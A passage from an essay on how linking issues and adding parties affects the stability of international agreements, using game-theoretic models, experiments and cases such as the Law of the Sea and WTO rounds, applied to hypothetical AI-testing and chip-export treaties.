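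| | Game with benefit 5 | Game with benefit 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlinked | 74.1% | 37.5% |
| Linked | 87.2% | 64.4% |

Cooperation rose in both games, but more in the less valuable one. Most players who cooperated in the linked version had learned a strategy that Donahue and colleagues call Linked Tit-for-Tat. They cooperated fully only with a partner who had just cooperated in both games. If the partner defected in either game, they cooperated less in both.

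Linkage helped the simulated players by increasing the number of strategies that keep a partner honest. Moving slack can't be the main explanation, because these players did not discount the future at all and so could sustain cooperation in each game separately. Without linkage, a partner gains by cheating if a player forgives more than 80% of breaches in the more valuable game or more than 67% in the other. With linkage, only a weighted average of the two forgiveness rates has to stay below a limit. A player could never retaliate in the less valuable game and still deter breaches there by withholding cooperation in the more valuable game one time in five. Similarly, a government could respond to a partner's skipped tests by restricting chip exports while continuing its own testing.

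With more such strategies available, players found them more easily and kept them longer. When the games were unlinked, about 1,000 randomly generated newcomers appeared before one displaced an established strategy of cooperating in both games, compared with more than 18,000 when the games were linked. Linking leaves fewer ways to profit from cheating because a newcomer that cheats in one game risks losing its partner's cooperation in both. The newcomers that succeeded in the linked version were also more likely to be cooperative, so cooperation broke down less often when the strategy changed.

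Donahue and colleagues also let players remember their own last moves. The unlinked strategy that did well in these runs was stable only if the benefit in every game was at least twice the cost. The linked version required only that total benefits be at least twice total costs. The warnings and reports from the earlier example would fail the unlinked condition, since 1.5 is less than 2, but meet the linked one, since 6.5 is more than 4.

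Linking issues slightly reduced cooperation in coordination games, so an agreement on a common AI test that gives access to every party's market might work better without threats on other issues.

The benefit of linking issues also depends on whether the same parties meet on each issue. Basak and Sengupta (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks*, modeled networks where players could have different partners in each of two games. Linkage raised cooperation only when the two sets of partners overlapped substantially and players seldom misremembered what others had done. Similarly, a state can threaten to withhold chips only from states that buy its chips, and these may not be the states whose testing worries it most.

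### Students who played two games at once

Rossetti and colleagues tested the same idea on people and found the opposite result. They assigned 316 students at the University of Exeter to one of three treatments. Some played a single repeated game with one partner, others played two games at once with the same partner, and the rest played two games at once with a different partner in each. A student could give up 2 points to give the partner 4 in the high-benefit game, or 3 in the low-benefit game. Play lasted at least 20 rounds, after which each further round had a 50% chance of happening.

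| | High-benefit game | Low-benefit game |
|---|---|---|
| One game only | 78.6% | 70.3% |
| Two games, same partner | 60.5% | 54.0% |
| Two games, different partners | 62.4% | 52.2% |

Students who played two games cooperated less in each than students who played only one, and having the same partner in both games made almost no difference. The drops in cooperation in the high-benefit game are statistically significant. For the low-benefit game, the paper's text and p-values are inconsistent about which of the two drops is significant. Rossetti and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Laferrière and colleagues found similar cooperation with the same and different partners, though it had no single-game group for comparison.

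The students did link their games when they had the same partner in both. If the partner had cooperated in both games, a student cooperated in the high-benefit game 90.5% of the time. If the partner had cooperated only in that game, the rate fell to 64.8%. Among students with a different partner in each game, the rate fell only from 85.8% to 84.2%. So students with the same partner punished across games, much as the simulated players did, but this did not increase cooperation.

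Retaliation alone doesn't explain the difference, since some of it appeared in the first round, before there was any breach to retaliate against. Rossetti and colleagues suggest that people may treat playing two games at once as a different kind of task from playing one. Their simulations had predicted more cooperation with a single partner, but could also produce less if the simulated players had certain habits, such as *narrow bracketing*, which means changing strategy in one game without considering the effect on the other.

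It is uncertain how far this result applies to governments. The students were anonymous and earned an average bonus of £1.39. Governments can negotiate for months and write down which breach will bring which response. They can also assign staff to each issue, which should make several issues easier to track at once. The experiment also did not test linkage where it could help most, which is when one issue is failing and a stronger one could support it. Even the low-benefit game reached 70.3% when students played it alone.

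But dividing issues among ministries makes narrow bracketing more likely. A trade ministry might relax chip controls to help exporters without considering how this affects the threat behind a testing agreement. Donahue and colleagues illustrated their unlinked case with a similar example, in which two companies compete in two regions and leave each region to an independent unit. The experiment is therefore a reason to doubt that linkage will arise and work by itself when two governments deal with each other on many issues. It is weaker evidence about a treaty that states the link in its text.

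### Alliances and farm trade

The evidence from diplomacy favours linkage more. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, studied European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945. Treaty collections omit failed talks, so he combined a database of alliance treaties with his own data on failed negotiations. He then matched talks in which a state offered trade cooperation with similar talks in which none did, and found that the offers substantially raised the probability of agreement. *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, a University of Michigan dissertation on the same question, found that economic offers raised it by 36 percentage points.

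However, of 308 alliance negotiations involving European powers between 1815 and 1945, 181 ended in agreement and only 20 included an offer of trade or aid. Historians may also have failed to record some offers in talks that collapsed. Allowing for these missing offers reduces the largest possible effect of a trade offer to 23 points.

The effect also depended on the period. Before 1860, when free-trade agreements were not yet accepted in European diplomacy, offers of trade seem to have lowered the chance of an alliance, though the sample is very small. In 1816, Spain wanted British help against rebellions in its colonies. Britain asked Spain to open those colonies to trade in return, and Spain refused. The theory of exchange would predict this, since a linked issue helps only if the parties value it differently enough to trade.

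These studies concern whether states reach a deal, while Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, examined whether they keep it. He studied *buffer states*, which lie between two rivals that are at war or have recently fought. Their allies have strong reasons to abandon them because they are prone to invasion. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer opportunistic violations by their allies and fewer attacks by outsiders than those in other arrangements, and they more often avoided invasion and occupation.

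This is the closest historical evidence for the enforcement effect, and it comes from a hard case. But governments chose which alliances would include trade. An ally that already meant to stay may have been more willing to open its markets, so the trade provisions may partly reflect commitment rather than cause it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised the same problem about treaty compliance in general.

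Linkage can also work by changing who lobbies at home. Davis (2001), in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, studied agriculture, where farmers in rich countries had long blocked imports. She compared 267 cases in which the United States negotiated with Japan and the European Union over commodities between 1970 and 1999. Some talks covered only farm products, while others were packages in which governments had to accept or reject farm and industrial terms together.

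Japan and Europe were both substantially more likely to agree to major liberalisation when farm trade was negotiated in a package with other issues. Manufacturers who wanted access to foreign markets could get it only if the farm terms passed too, so they had a reason to lobby against the farmers. In the Uruguay Round, a set of world trade talks that ended in the 1990s, the European Union agreed to cut domestic farm subsidies by 20%. In narrower disputes, it kept its ban on American beef despite retaliatory sanctions, and in 1998 Japan rejected demands to lower its barriers to fish imports. Legal pressure had a less consistent effect, since a ruling against a policy was the most important single factor in negotiations with Japan but had no significant effect on Europe.

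The 267 cases are not independent, because one round of talks could cover many commodities. Governments may also have included products in a package because they were already prepared to give way on them. Still, the comparison holds the sector constant, and the same pattern appears in two very different political systems. In *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, Davis (2004) added case studies that traced how linkage changed the lobbying, and argued that institutions strengthen the effect by making the link credible.

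For AI, this suggests that a testing treaty would gain domestic support if it also covered chip sales. AI developers might resist the tests, but chipmakers would want the treaty to pass. Chipmakers would help only while they believed their government could not get the chip terms without the testing terms, so they would have no reason to help if negotiators could settle chip sales first and leave testing for later.

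## When adding issues weakens a package

Each issue added to a package can use up the deal's spare deterrence, expose it to more disputes, make its threats harder to believe, or stop the parties from reaching a deal at all. States may still be tempted to keep adding issues, because a strong issue can support a weak one. Mansbridge and Martin (2013), in *Negotiating Agreement in Politics*, advise negotiators to link issues so that each party gains on its high priorities and gives way on its low ones, but their advice is about reaching a deal rather than keeping it stable.

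### How many weak issues a strong one can carry

In the earlier example, two states linked an exchange of warnings about security flaws to an exchange of reports on training runs. At a *δ* of 0.5, the warnings (*b* = 5, *c* = 1) have a slack of 3, while the reports (*b* = 1.5, *c* = 1) fall short by 0.5. The package therefore holds with up to six issues like the reports and fails with a seventh.

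| Weak issues added to the warnings | Value of keeping the package | Value of breaching it | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 11 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 7 | 15 | 15.5 | −0.5 |

A state that breaks its commitment on one linked issue does best to break its commitments on all of them, so adding the seventh issue also ends cooperation on warnings, which would be stable on its own.

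Montez, Laferrière and colleagues (2021), in *Multigame contact and cooperation*, found the same danger with two prisoner's dilemmas, an easy one where cheating gains little and a hard one where it gains more. With the payoffs they used, cooperation requires a *δ* of at least 0.11 in the easy game, 0.52 in the hard game and 0.375 when the two are linked. At a *δ* of 0.3, players can therefore cooperate in the easy game if they keep the games separate, but in neither game if they link them.

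States can avoid this by choosing which issues to add. They can stop at six weak issues, or add another strong issue, which can support six more weak ones. But neither state knows the other's payoffs exactly, so they would be wise to stop before six. With three weak issues, the package still holds if *δ* falls to 0.42, but with six, any fall breaks it. States may also have less choice over the issues when a party demands a weak one as a condition of joining.

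Timing can make the slack more useful. Montez and colleagues also modelled a version in which players see the result of the hard game before they play the easy one. A cheater can then gain in only one game before the punishment starts, and the *δ* required for the linked pair falls from 0.375 to about 0.06. Governments could copy this by making reports due before each exchange of warnings. However, when the researchers tested this version with 128 students, those with the same partner in both games did not cooperate more overall than those with different partners.

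### How one dispute can suspend everything

States sometimes accuse each other of breaches that never happened. Suppose each issue in a package has a 5% chance of causing such a false accusation every year, these chances are independent, and any false accusation suspends the whole package.

| Issues in the package | Chance of surviving a year | Average time to the first false alarm |
|---|---|---|
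| 1 | 95% | 20 years |
| 3 | 86% | 7 years |
| 10 | 60% | 2.5 years |

A package would do better than this if its alarms tended to come together, for instance because one unreliable intelligence source produced them all.

False alarms also reduce slack, because a deal that may end by accident is worth less to keep. If an alarm ends the package for good, a state must multiply *δ* by the chance that the package survives the year. With a yearly *δ* of 0.5, the warnings can then support only two weak issues instead of six. With two, the lower *δ* is 0.43, above the 0.375 that the package needs, but with three it is 0.41, just below the required 0.42.

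Economists have found the same problem among firms that collude in several markets. Thomas, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, showed that linking a market where firms observe each other perfectly to one where they don't may fail to raise profits, even when firms in the first market have more than enough incentive to keep colluding. Montez and colleagues describe a later model by Thomas and Willig in which a mistaken punishment spreads from one game to all the others. If the players observe one game very poorly, they do better without the link. In an AI agreement, chip sales are easier to monitor than the quality of safety tests, so if the two were linked, a false alarm about testing could disrupt the chip trade.

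The obvious remedy is proportionate suspension, in which an alarm suspends only the issue in dispute. This preserves the other issues, but it also removes the threat of losing them, which deterred cheating on the weak ones. As a compromise, the states could respond to a breach of one weak issue by ending that issue and cutting the exchange of warnings by an eighth. The cheater saves 1 now and loses 0.5 on the weak issue and 0.5 on the warnings in later periods, so it gains nothing. With up to six weak issues, this deters cheating as effectively as a threat to end everything, but each state loses only 1 per period after a false alarm instead of 7.

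International law allows such partial responses. A state entitled to suspend a treaty under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention may instead suspend only part of it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has more detailed rules. Retaliation has to match the harm done and should start in the same sector. A state may move to other sectors or agreements only if retaliating in the same sector would be impracticable or ineffective. In 2000, WTO arbitrators let Ecuador respond to Europe's restrictions on banana imports partly by suspending intellectual-property protections. Ecuador imported too little from Europe for restrictions on goods alone to be an effective threat.

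Partial punishment can also go wrong when the players haven't agreed on it beforehand. Laferrière, Montez and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay of Cooperation and Coordination in Indefinitely Repeated Games*, had people play a prisoner's dilemma alongside a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best if they both cooperate, but cooperating is risky because the other player might not. Having the same partner in both games could reduce cooperation and coordination. Many players punished a breach only in the game where it happened, which didn't deter enough, and occasional punishment across games destabilised both games. This is a reason to write the response to each breach into the treaty.

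States could also wait for several alarms before ending the package. With ten issues, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 40%, but the chance of two or more is 9%. A state that cheated on many issues would probably set off several alarms, but one that cheated on a single issue might face only a small penalty.

### When a threat is too costly to carry out

Suppose the states have linked the warnings to six weak issues, and A breaches one of them. B stops its own side of that exchange and is worse off by 0.5 per period. If B carried out its threat to end everything else, it would lose another 6.5 per period, 13 times as much. A can therefore expect B to keep the rest of the package, and may then breach a second weak issue and a third, because B would still lose too much each time by ending the package. Adding issues makes the threat less believable because B would lose more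 by carrying it out, while each breach stays the same size.

In the main experiment by Montez and colleagues, 436 students played the easy and the hard game together, with either the same partner in both or a different partner in each. Some cooperated in both games and then faced a breach in only one. When each round had a 50% chance of leading to another, these students responded as follows.

| Response in the next round | Same partner | Different partners |
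|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both games | 30% | 17% |
| Cooperate in only one | 45% | 68% |
| Cooperate in neither | 25% | 15% |

Students with the same partner in both games were more likely than those with different partners to overlook the breach completely, but also more likely to punish it in both games. Full cooperation and full defection were both more common among them, but these effects cancelled out, so average cooperation was about the same.

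The threat of a smaller penalty is easier to believe. B would lose only 0.5 per period by cutting the warnings by an eighth, and it might accept that loss to protect the other weak issues. The treaty could also make the cut automatic, so B's government wouldn't have to decide during a crisis. But an automatic penalty would also apply to false alarms, unless the treaty allowed time to investigate them first.

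### Why larger packages are harder to negotiate

Sebenius noted that adding issues can complicate a negotiation because the issues may be connected in unforeseen ways and negotiators need more information. Each government knows the worst terms it would accept on an issue but can only guess at the other's, and both have reason to claim they need better terms than they do. If nothing is final until everything is agreed, a government can withhold consent on an issue it hardly cares about until it gets a concession on another.

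Each issue may also create opponents at home. If each one brings in a group with an independent 10% chance of blocking ratification, a three-issue package has a 73% chance of being ratified and a ten-issue package has a 35% chance.

But adding an issue can also bring in supporters, such as the manufacturers in Davis's study of farm trade. Negotiating issues separately can also prevent good deals. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler ran a laboratory experiment in which bargainers had to agree on prices and on which issues to include. The bargainers often chose the best set of issues despite lacking information, but reaching beneficial agreements depended heavily on being able to make offers on several issues together.

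### What happens when people negotiate more issues

In *Expanding the pie or spoiling the cake?*, Warsitzka, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pooled studies covering 38,063 negotiations to see how the number of issues affected joint gains. They found no effect up to three issues and a negative effect beyond that. In data on 21,271 negotiations, the number of issues had no detectable effect on how often talks failed. On this evidence, a long agenda mainly makes negotiators miss good trades.

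In *When less is more*, Arnold and O'Connor tried to isolate the downside of complexity. They paired up 312 students to negotiate the details of a class trip and project, with either three or seven issues to settle. Each person could earn at most 1,300 points in both cases, so the extra issues added complexity without adding value. Splitting every issue down the middle gave each person 650 points, and the best trades gave each 1,000.

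| | Three issues | Seven issues |
|---|---|---|
| Average goal before the talks | 920 | 806 |
| Average result | 789 | 737 |
| Share of the extra gains from trading | 40% | 25% |

Students with seven issues also made larger errors when estimating their partner's payoffs. Lack of time probably doesn't explain the difference, since they used only 19 of their 30 minutes. But the experiment kept the total fixed, so it left out the main reason for adding issues, which is to have more to trade. In the thesis *On Solving Puzzles with Numerous Pieces*, Warsitzka (2020) concluded that people with more issues get better deals in absolute terms but worse ones relative to what was possible. In a breach, a party loses the gains it actually has, so a large package with many missed trades could still have more slack than a small, efficient one.

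Part of the problem is how people organise a long agenda. *How cognitive issue bracketing affects interdependent decision-making in negotiations* (2022) reports four experiments with 815 participants. People who had more issues divided them into more small groups, and they missed trades between issues they had put in separate groups. *Structuring success* (2026) found that setting an agenda of packages improved results when there were many issues, but only if every package stayed open until the final agreement. Keeping packages open helps negotiators find trades, but it also lets a government refuse to settle one issue until it gets what it wants on another.

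Missed opportunities may also affect how people feel about a deal. Program on Negotiation's *When More is Less* describes work by Charles Naquin in which people who negotiated four issues were more satisfied than those who negotiated a longer list. A dissatisfied government might try to reopen a treaty, but these studies did not test whether agreements last. Their participants mostly negotiated alone for points, while governments have years and large delegations.

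### The Law of the Sea

The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea (1973 to 1982) produced a single treaty on almost every use of the oceans. Naval powers wanted free passage through straits, coastal states wanted control of fish and oil out to 200 nautical miles, and developing countries wanted a share of the minerals on the deep seabed. Delegates negotiated these issues as a package. The convention bars reservations unless it expressly permits them, so a state can't join but opt out of whichever parts it dislikes.

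The seabed mining terms of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea kept most industrial countries out. They limited production and required companies to transfer technology. The United States voted against the convention in 1982, and Britain and West Germany did not sign it. It did not enter into force until 1994, and nearly all the states that had ratified it by then were developing countries. That year, a further agreement removed the production limits and the technology requirement and gave industrial states more influence over seabed decisions. Germany, Japan, France and Britain had all joined by 1997, but the United States still hasn't.

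The navigation rights in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea were supposed to compensate industrial states for its seabed mining terms, but those states could keep the rights without joining. In 1983, President Reagan rejected the seabed terms, claimed a 200-mile economic zone for the United States and announced that it would follow the convention's rules on navigation. Tommy Koh, the conference's last president, had argued that states could not pick the parts they liked. But no coastal state was likely to close a strait to the American navy over seabed mining, so the threat to deny navigation rights to states that didn't join wasn't credible.

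The 1994 change is some evidence that parties can repair a package by fixing the one issue that overloads it. But this evidence is confounded, because commercial seabed mining had turned out to be much further off than negotiators expected in the 1970s, which made the seabed terms easier for everyone to give up.

Disputes have not spread through the whole convention either. In 2016, a tribunal ruled for the Philippines against China's claims in the South China Sea, and China rejected the ruling. The other parties kept applying the rest of the convention to China, which protected the package but left China with little to lose under the treaty by ignoring the ruling.

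### The Uruguay and Doha Rounds

In world trade talks, a similar all-or-nothing rule worked once and then failed. The Uruguay Round (1986–1994) covered farm goods, services, intellectual property and other subjects, and created the WTO. Governments had to accept almost all the results together, a rule called the *single undertaking*. In the previous round, they could choose which of several new codes to sign, and many developing countries stayed out of most of them.

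After joining the WTO, the United States and the European Community withdrew from the old trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. A country that refused the Uruguay package therefore stood to lose its guaranteed access to their markets.

The WTO launched the Doha Round in 2001 under the same rule, with about 20 subjects. When talks broke down in July 2008, Pascal Lamy, the WTO's director-general, said positions had converged on 18 of them. The talks had stopped at the nineteenth, a safeguard that would have let developing countries raise tariffs when farm imports surged. By 2015, members could no longer agree to continue the round. Warsitzka notes that all earlier rounds had ended in agreement, but also that Doha failed for many reasons.

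The length of the agenda can't fully explain Doha's failure, because the Uruguay Round was broad too. A government that blocked Doha kept everything it had won in the Uruguay Round, so it had much less to lose by refusing than it had in that earlier round. The number of governments had also grown, from 123 at the end of the Uruguay Round to more than 160 by 2015, and the effect of this growth is hard to separate from that of the agenda.

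WTO members later settled some Doha subjects separately, including customs procedures in 2013 and fishing subsidies in 2022. But India held up the customs agreement for several months in 2014 to get better terms on food stockpiles. So a government can hold up even a narrow agreement if it wants something else from the same partners.

### Which issues are worth adding

With perfect monitoring, an issue adds slack to a package if it would hold on its own and uses up slack if it wouldn't. False alarms make this test stricter. For example, at a *δ* of 0.5, a package of four exchanges like the warnings, each with a 5% yearly chance of a false alarm that would end all four, has a slack of 7.0. Adding an issue with a benefit of 2.5, a cost of 1 and the same risk of false alarms reduces the slack to 6.0. The issue would hold on its own, but in the package its false alarms could also end the four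 more valuable exchanges. Kept separate, it would have a slack of about 0.4 and wouldn't affect the other four.

Linking identical issues does not affect enforcement if monitoring is perfect. But if monitoring produces false alarms, and one alarm suspends cooperation on every issue, adding even an identical issue can weaken the package. An issue has no effect on the others if the parties always settle disputes about it separately.

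The order in which states add issues matters. A government with only a weak testing agreement has little to lose by linking it to chip sales, which are valuable and fairly easy to monitor. But a government that already has a working chip agreement would put it at risk by adding tests whose quality it can't check, unless the treaty limits how much a dispute over testing can affect the chip agreement.

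## What changes when more parties join

In an agreement between two states, each knows who is responsible if the other side's tests are missing, and it can retaliate without hurting anyone else. Neither is true once more states join. The American economist Mancur Olson made this problem famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that each member of a large group gets only a small share of what its contribution produces, and that nobody notices if it stops contributing. Members are therefore tempted to *free-ride*, which means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining themselves. Small groups do better, especially if one member benefits so much that it would provide the shared benefit alone.

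*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) applied the problem to states. More parties make it harder to identify common interests and negotiate terms. Only two governments had to find a way out of the Cuban missile crisis, while in 1914 it was difficult even to work out which states' interests mattered. A larger group is also more likely to include a state that cares little about the future or can't tell compliance from breach. If each state independently has a 10% chance of being such a state, a group of twenty has only a 12% chance of including none.

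Punishment also becomes less precise. Oye compares two prisoners with a group of twenty in which one confession could convict them all. A prisoner who retaliates by confessing next time harms the eighteen who stayed silent as well as the one who talked.

Axelrod and Keohane argue in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985) that reciprocity in a group requires members to be able to identify the offender, aim their retaliation at it and have enough reason to carry it out. Suppose five states have promised to test their models, and a dangerous model appears online anonymously. The five may not know which state's developer skipped the test, and any state that responds by ending its own tests endangers all the others.

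### How group size changes the patience required

Suppose *n* states each agree to contribute every period. A contribution takes *c* from the contributor and gives *a* to every party, including the contributor. Assume *a* is less than *c*, so no state would contribute for its own sake, and *na* is more than *c*, so all are better off if everyone contributes. After any breach, everyone stops contributing permanently.

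A state that keeps the agreement gets *na* − *c* in every period. A state that breaches it gets (*n* − 1)*a* once, from the others' contributions, and 0 afterwards. So it keeps the agreement when

(na − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ (n − 1)a,

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (c − a)/((n − 1)a).

The numerator is what a state gains by withholding its contribution, and the denominator is what it gets from everyone else's contributions. With two parties, this is the same as the earlier condition for the testing agreement.

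Adding parties can make this condition easier or harder to meet, depending on what happens to *a*. A warning about a security flaw is worth as much to each state when twenty receive it as when three do, so *a* stays fixed. At a shared research centre, more members means less computing time for each, so *a* falls. The table gives the lowest *δ* at which the agreement holds when *c* is 1.

| Parties | Each party gets 0.35 per contribution | Parties divide 1.5 per contribution |
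|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.65 |

With a fixed benefit per party, twenty states need far less patience than three, because a state that breaches loses the contributions of nineteen others instead of two. With a fixed total benefit, the agreement becomes harder to keep as it grows, but the required *δ* never rises above *c* divided by that total (0.67 here).

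If the benefit per party is fixed, a larger group can also tolerate slower detection. At a *δ* of 0.8, the agreement holds among five states if they take up to three periods to respond to a breach, and among twenty if they take up to ten. But false accusations become more common, as they do when a package gains issues. If each of twenty states has a 5% chance per year of facing a false accusation, and any accusation ends the agreement, it will last less than two years on average.

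### Experiments with larger groups

Barcelo and Capraro (2014), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, ran experiments on group size with people recruited online. In one experiment, each participant had 10 cents and could put any of it into a common pool. Every cent in the pool paid half a cent to each member of the group, whatever the group's size. People in groups of forty contributed significantly more than people in groups of four.

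In the other experiment, a participant could give up 10 cents to create a benefit of 30 cents, which the other members divided among themselves. People in groups of eleven cooperated less than people in pairs, but the evidence for this drop (p = 0.04) is weaker than the evidence for the rise in the first experiment (p = 0.0002).

Everyone played only once, so nobody could retaliate. The experiments therefore measured willingness to cooperate instead of the effect of threats. The first experiment also raised the stakes along with the group size. If everyone contributed everything, each person would receive 20 cents in a group of four and $2 in a group of forty.

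Evidence from repeated games is mixed. Barcelo and Capraro cite Zelmer's review of 27 common-pool experiments, which found a moderate positive effect of group size, significant only at the 10% level. They also cite an experiment that held the cost and total benefit constant. Pairs cooperated more than groups of three, but groups of three cooperated about as much as groups of four or five. This suggests that moving from two parties to three could matter more than any later addition, though one experiment with small groups isn't enough to establish that.

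### Why Barrett's coalition stops at three

The repeated game assumes that every state has already joined. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) also models the decision to join. States first choose whether to join. The members then decide together whether to contribute, and each outsider decides alone. Barrett assumed that members always comply, to see whether cooperation would still fail.

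Suppose that *c* is 1 and *a* is 0.35. An outsider never contributes, because it would give up 1 and get back only 0.35. Two members wouldn't contribute either, since each would give up 1 and receive 0.70. Three members would contribute, because each would receive 1.05.

| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
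| 5 | 0.75 | 1.75 |

If one of three members leaves, the other two stop contributing and the leaver gets 0 instead of 0.05, so all three stay. An outsider that joined them would get 0.40 instead of 1.05, so it stays out. A coalition of four is unstable because any member could leave and get 1.05 while the other three kept contributing.

The coalition has three members no matter how many states there are. With twenty states, the three members get 0.15 between them and the seventeen outsiders get 17.85, a total of 18. If all twenty contributed, each would get 6, for a total of 120. The stable agreement therefore secures 15% of the possible gains. It would secure 60% with five states and 3% with a hundred.

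In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above *c*/*a*. If *a* were 0.06, seventeen of the twenty states would join, but full cooperation would then be worth a total of just 4. Barrett concluded that states can sustain global cooperation only when it would gain them little compared with acting separately.

### Whether the others would carry out the punishment

This result seems to contradict the repeated game, in which twenty states with the same payoffs could all cooperate at a *δ* of only 0.10. But that cooperation depends on the threat that if one state breaches, the other nineteen will stop contributing for good. Each of them would lose 6 per period to punish one offender, so, as in the two-state game, they have good reason to drop the punishment.

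Barrett therefore required agreements to be *renegotiation-proof*, meaning that the states that carry out a punishment must not prefer, as a group, to cancel it. He had already used this requirement in one of his 1994 models. In 1998 he studied a punishment milder than a permanent breakdown, in which the offender contributes for a period while the others don't, and then everyone cooperates again.

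While the offender makes amends, each of the others gets 0.35 from its contribution. If they forgave it at once, each would get *na* − *c*, which is 0.05 in a group of three and 0.40 in a group of four. They therefore prefer to punish in a group of three but to forgive in a group of four, where the threat is no longer credible, so the limit is again three.

But suppose only two of the other nineteen states suspend their contributions while the offender makes amends. The offender gained 0.65 by its breach and now loses 0.70, which is enough to deter a state with a *δ* of at least 0.93. The two punishers each get 6.30 instead of 6, so they have no reason to forgive. The remaining seventeen each get 5.30 and would prefer to cancel the punishment.

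Barrett considered such partial punishments and rejected them because the states that kept contributing would object. Allowing payments between states doesn't help, because the seventeen lose 11.9 in total and could compensate the two punishers, who gain only 0.6. His limit therefore depends on the other members being able to overrule the punishers or pay them not to retaliate. A treaty might hold a larger group together if it gave particular states the right to retaliate and did not leave that decision to the full membership.

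### What the linear payoffs assume

In Barrett's example, every contribution adds 0.35 per state, whether it is the first or the twentieth. Hauert and McAvoy (2024) argue in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* that such constant returns are probably the exception outside laboratories, and they analyse what happens when the value of a contribution depends on how many others contribute.

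Suppose five states can each give up 1 unit of value to contribute, and *k* contributions are worth *k*²/5 units to every state. The first contribution adds 0.2 units per state, while the fifth adds 1.8. A state gains by contributing if at least three others do, and loses if fewer than two do. The outcome is therefore stable if all five contribute or if none do. The states need confidence in one another more than they need threats, and wide membership helps to sustain itself.

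If the early contributions are the most valuable, a few states may secure most of the possible gains. Suppose five successive contributions add 1.8, 1.4, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 to each state's benefit. Two states will contribute without any agreement, and a third neither gains nor loses by joining them. These three contributors secure 90% of the possible gains, so free-riding matters much less than in Barrett's linear example.

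The number of agreements also matters. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports that Barrett's result still holds with two agreements instead of one if there are many players. In the example with twenty states, a second group of three would raise the total gain from 18 to 36, out of a possible 120. But by the same arithmetic, six separate groups of three would also be stable and would raise the gain to 108.

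Members of each group would contribute only while all three did, so if one state left, the other two would stop. In a single agreement of eighteen members, the other seventeen would keep contributing if one left. The three-member groups would be fragile, however, because each member gains only 0.05 by staying and would rather be one of the two states left outside.

Dividing states into groups doesn't always help them cooperate. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022) simulated players who copied successful strategies, mostly from their own group. Separate groups raised cooperation when its benefit was small and lowered it when the benefit was large. Cooperative groups attracted imitators, but small groups also favoured strategies for outdoing a partner.

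Governments may have reasons to join that Barrett's model leaves out. In *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler, 2024), politicians want future policy to be sustainable but are tempted to spend while in office. A treaty lets them constrain their successors. More countries sign than in the standard model, especially where politics is unstable and polarised. Political instability can therefore encourage a government to sign a treaty, but it can also make a later government less patient about keeping it.

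### Institutions that find and punish offenders

A larger group can do better if it can punish a breach without ending cooperation. In the example with twenty states, each state saves 0.65 per period by not contributing. A penalty slightly above that would remove the temptation, and the other nineteen states could impose it together by each inflicting a loss of about 0.035. Having more states then helps, provided that they can agree on who the offender is and lose little by punishing it.

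Jonathan Bendor and Dilip Mookherjee compared ways of organising collective action in *Institutional Structure and the Logic of Ongoing Collective Action* (1987). Reciprocity among all members worked well when everyone could see what everyone else had done, but it deteriorated quickly once monitoring became uncertain. Rewards and penalties from a central body then became more valuable. The best results often came from combining reciprocity within small subgroups with a central body that rewarded or penalised those subgroups.

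States can also punish breaches that didn't harm them. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), Michihiro Kandori showed that people who keep changing partners can still cooperate if cheating one partner leads others to punish the cheat. This is much easier if people have reliable information about each new partner's past conduct. Without it, they can only punish whoever they meet next, so one breach can spread defection through the whole community. An international body that investigates accusations and publishes its findings could supply that information, even if it had no power to punish.

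Rules also help by defining what counts as a breach. During the Cold War, Japan and most NATO members used a committee called CoCom to limit sales of militarily useful technology to the Soviet bloc. Oye notes that CoCom's list of forbidden exports prevented needless retaliation over goods that weren't on it.

Creating such a body itself requires states to cooperate. Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* that maintaining an international regime is easier than creating one. A body that a few states set up in favourable conditions might therefore survive growing to a size that would have prevented its creation.

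### Trade penalties and clubs

Trade restrictions can make staying out of an agreement expensive, even when outsiders still benefit from others' restraint. Barrett developed the idea in *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997). A state can aim a trade restriction at the countries that refuse to contribute, whereas withdrawing its own contribution harms everyone.

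In the example with twenty states, an outsider needs to lose more than 0.65 per period before it prefers to join. Suppose each member can impose a loss of 0.05 per period on every outsider by restricting trade. Thirteen members can impose a loss of 0.65, which leaves outsiders indifferent, and a fourteenth raises it to 0.70, so every remaining outsider wants to join. With fewer than thirteen members, the loss is too small to make outsiders join, and the coalition may never grow past three. A treaty can address this by entering into force only once enough states have ratified it, so that no state has to join before the threat works.

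William Nordhaus studied a similar arrangement in *Climate Clubs* (2015), using a model of 15 regions. Members agreed on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from nonmembers. Without the tariff, no club achieved much more than regions did acting alone. Small tariffs were enough to attract wide membership at low carbon prices, but at $100 a ton even a 10% tariff left most regions outside.

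A trade penalty can therefore support a wide agreement if the burden of membership is small compared with the value of access to members' markets. Members must also be willing to impose the penalty, even though trade restrictions hurt their own importers and consumers. A small club that cut off trade with most of the world might hurt itself more than the outsiders.

### Starting small and letting members differ

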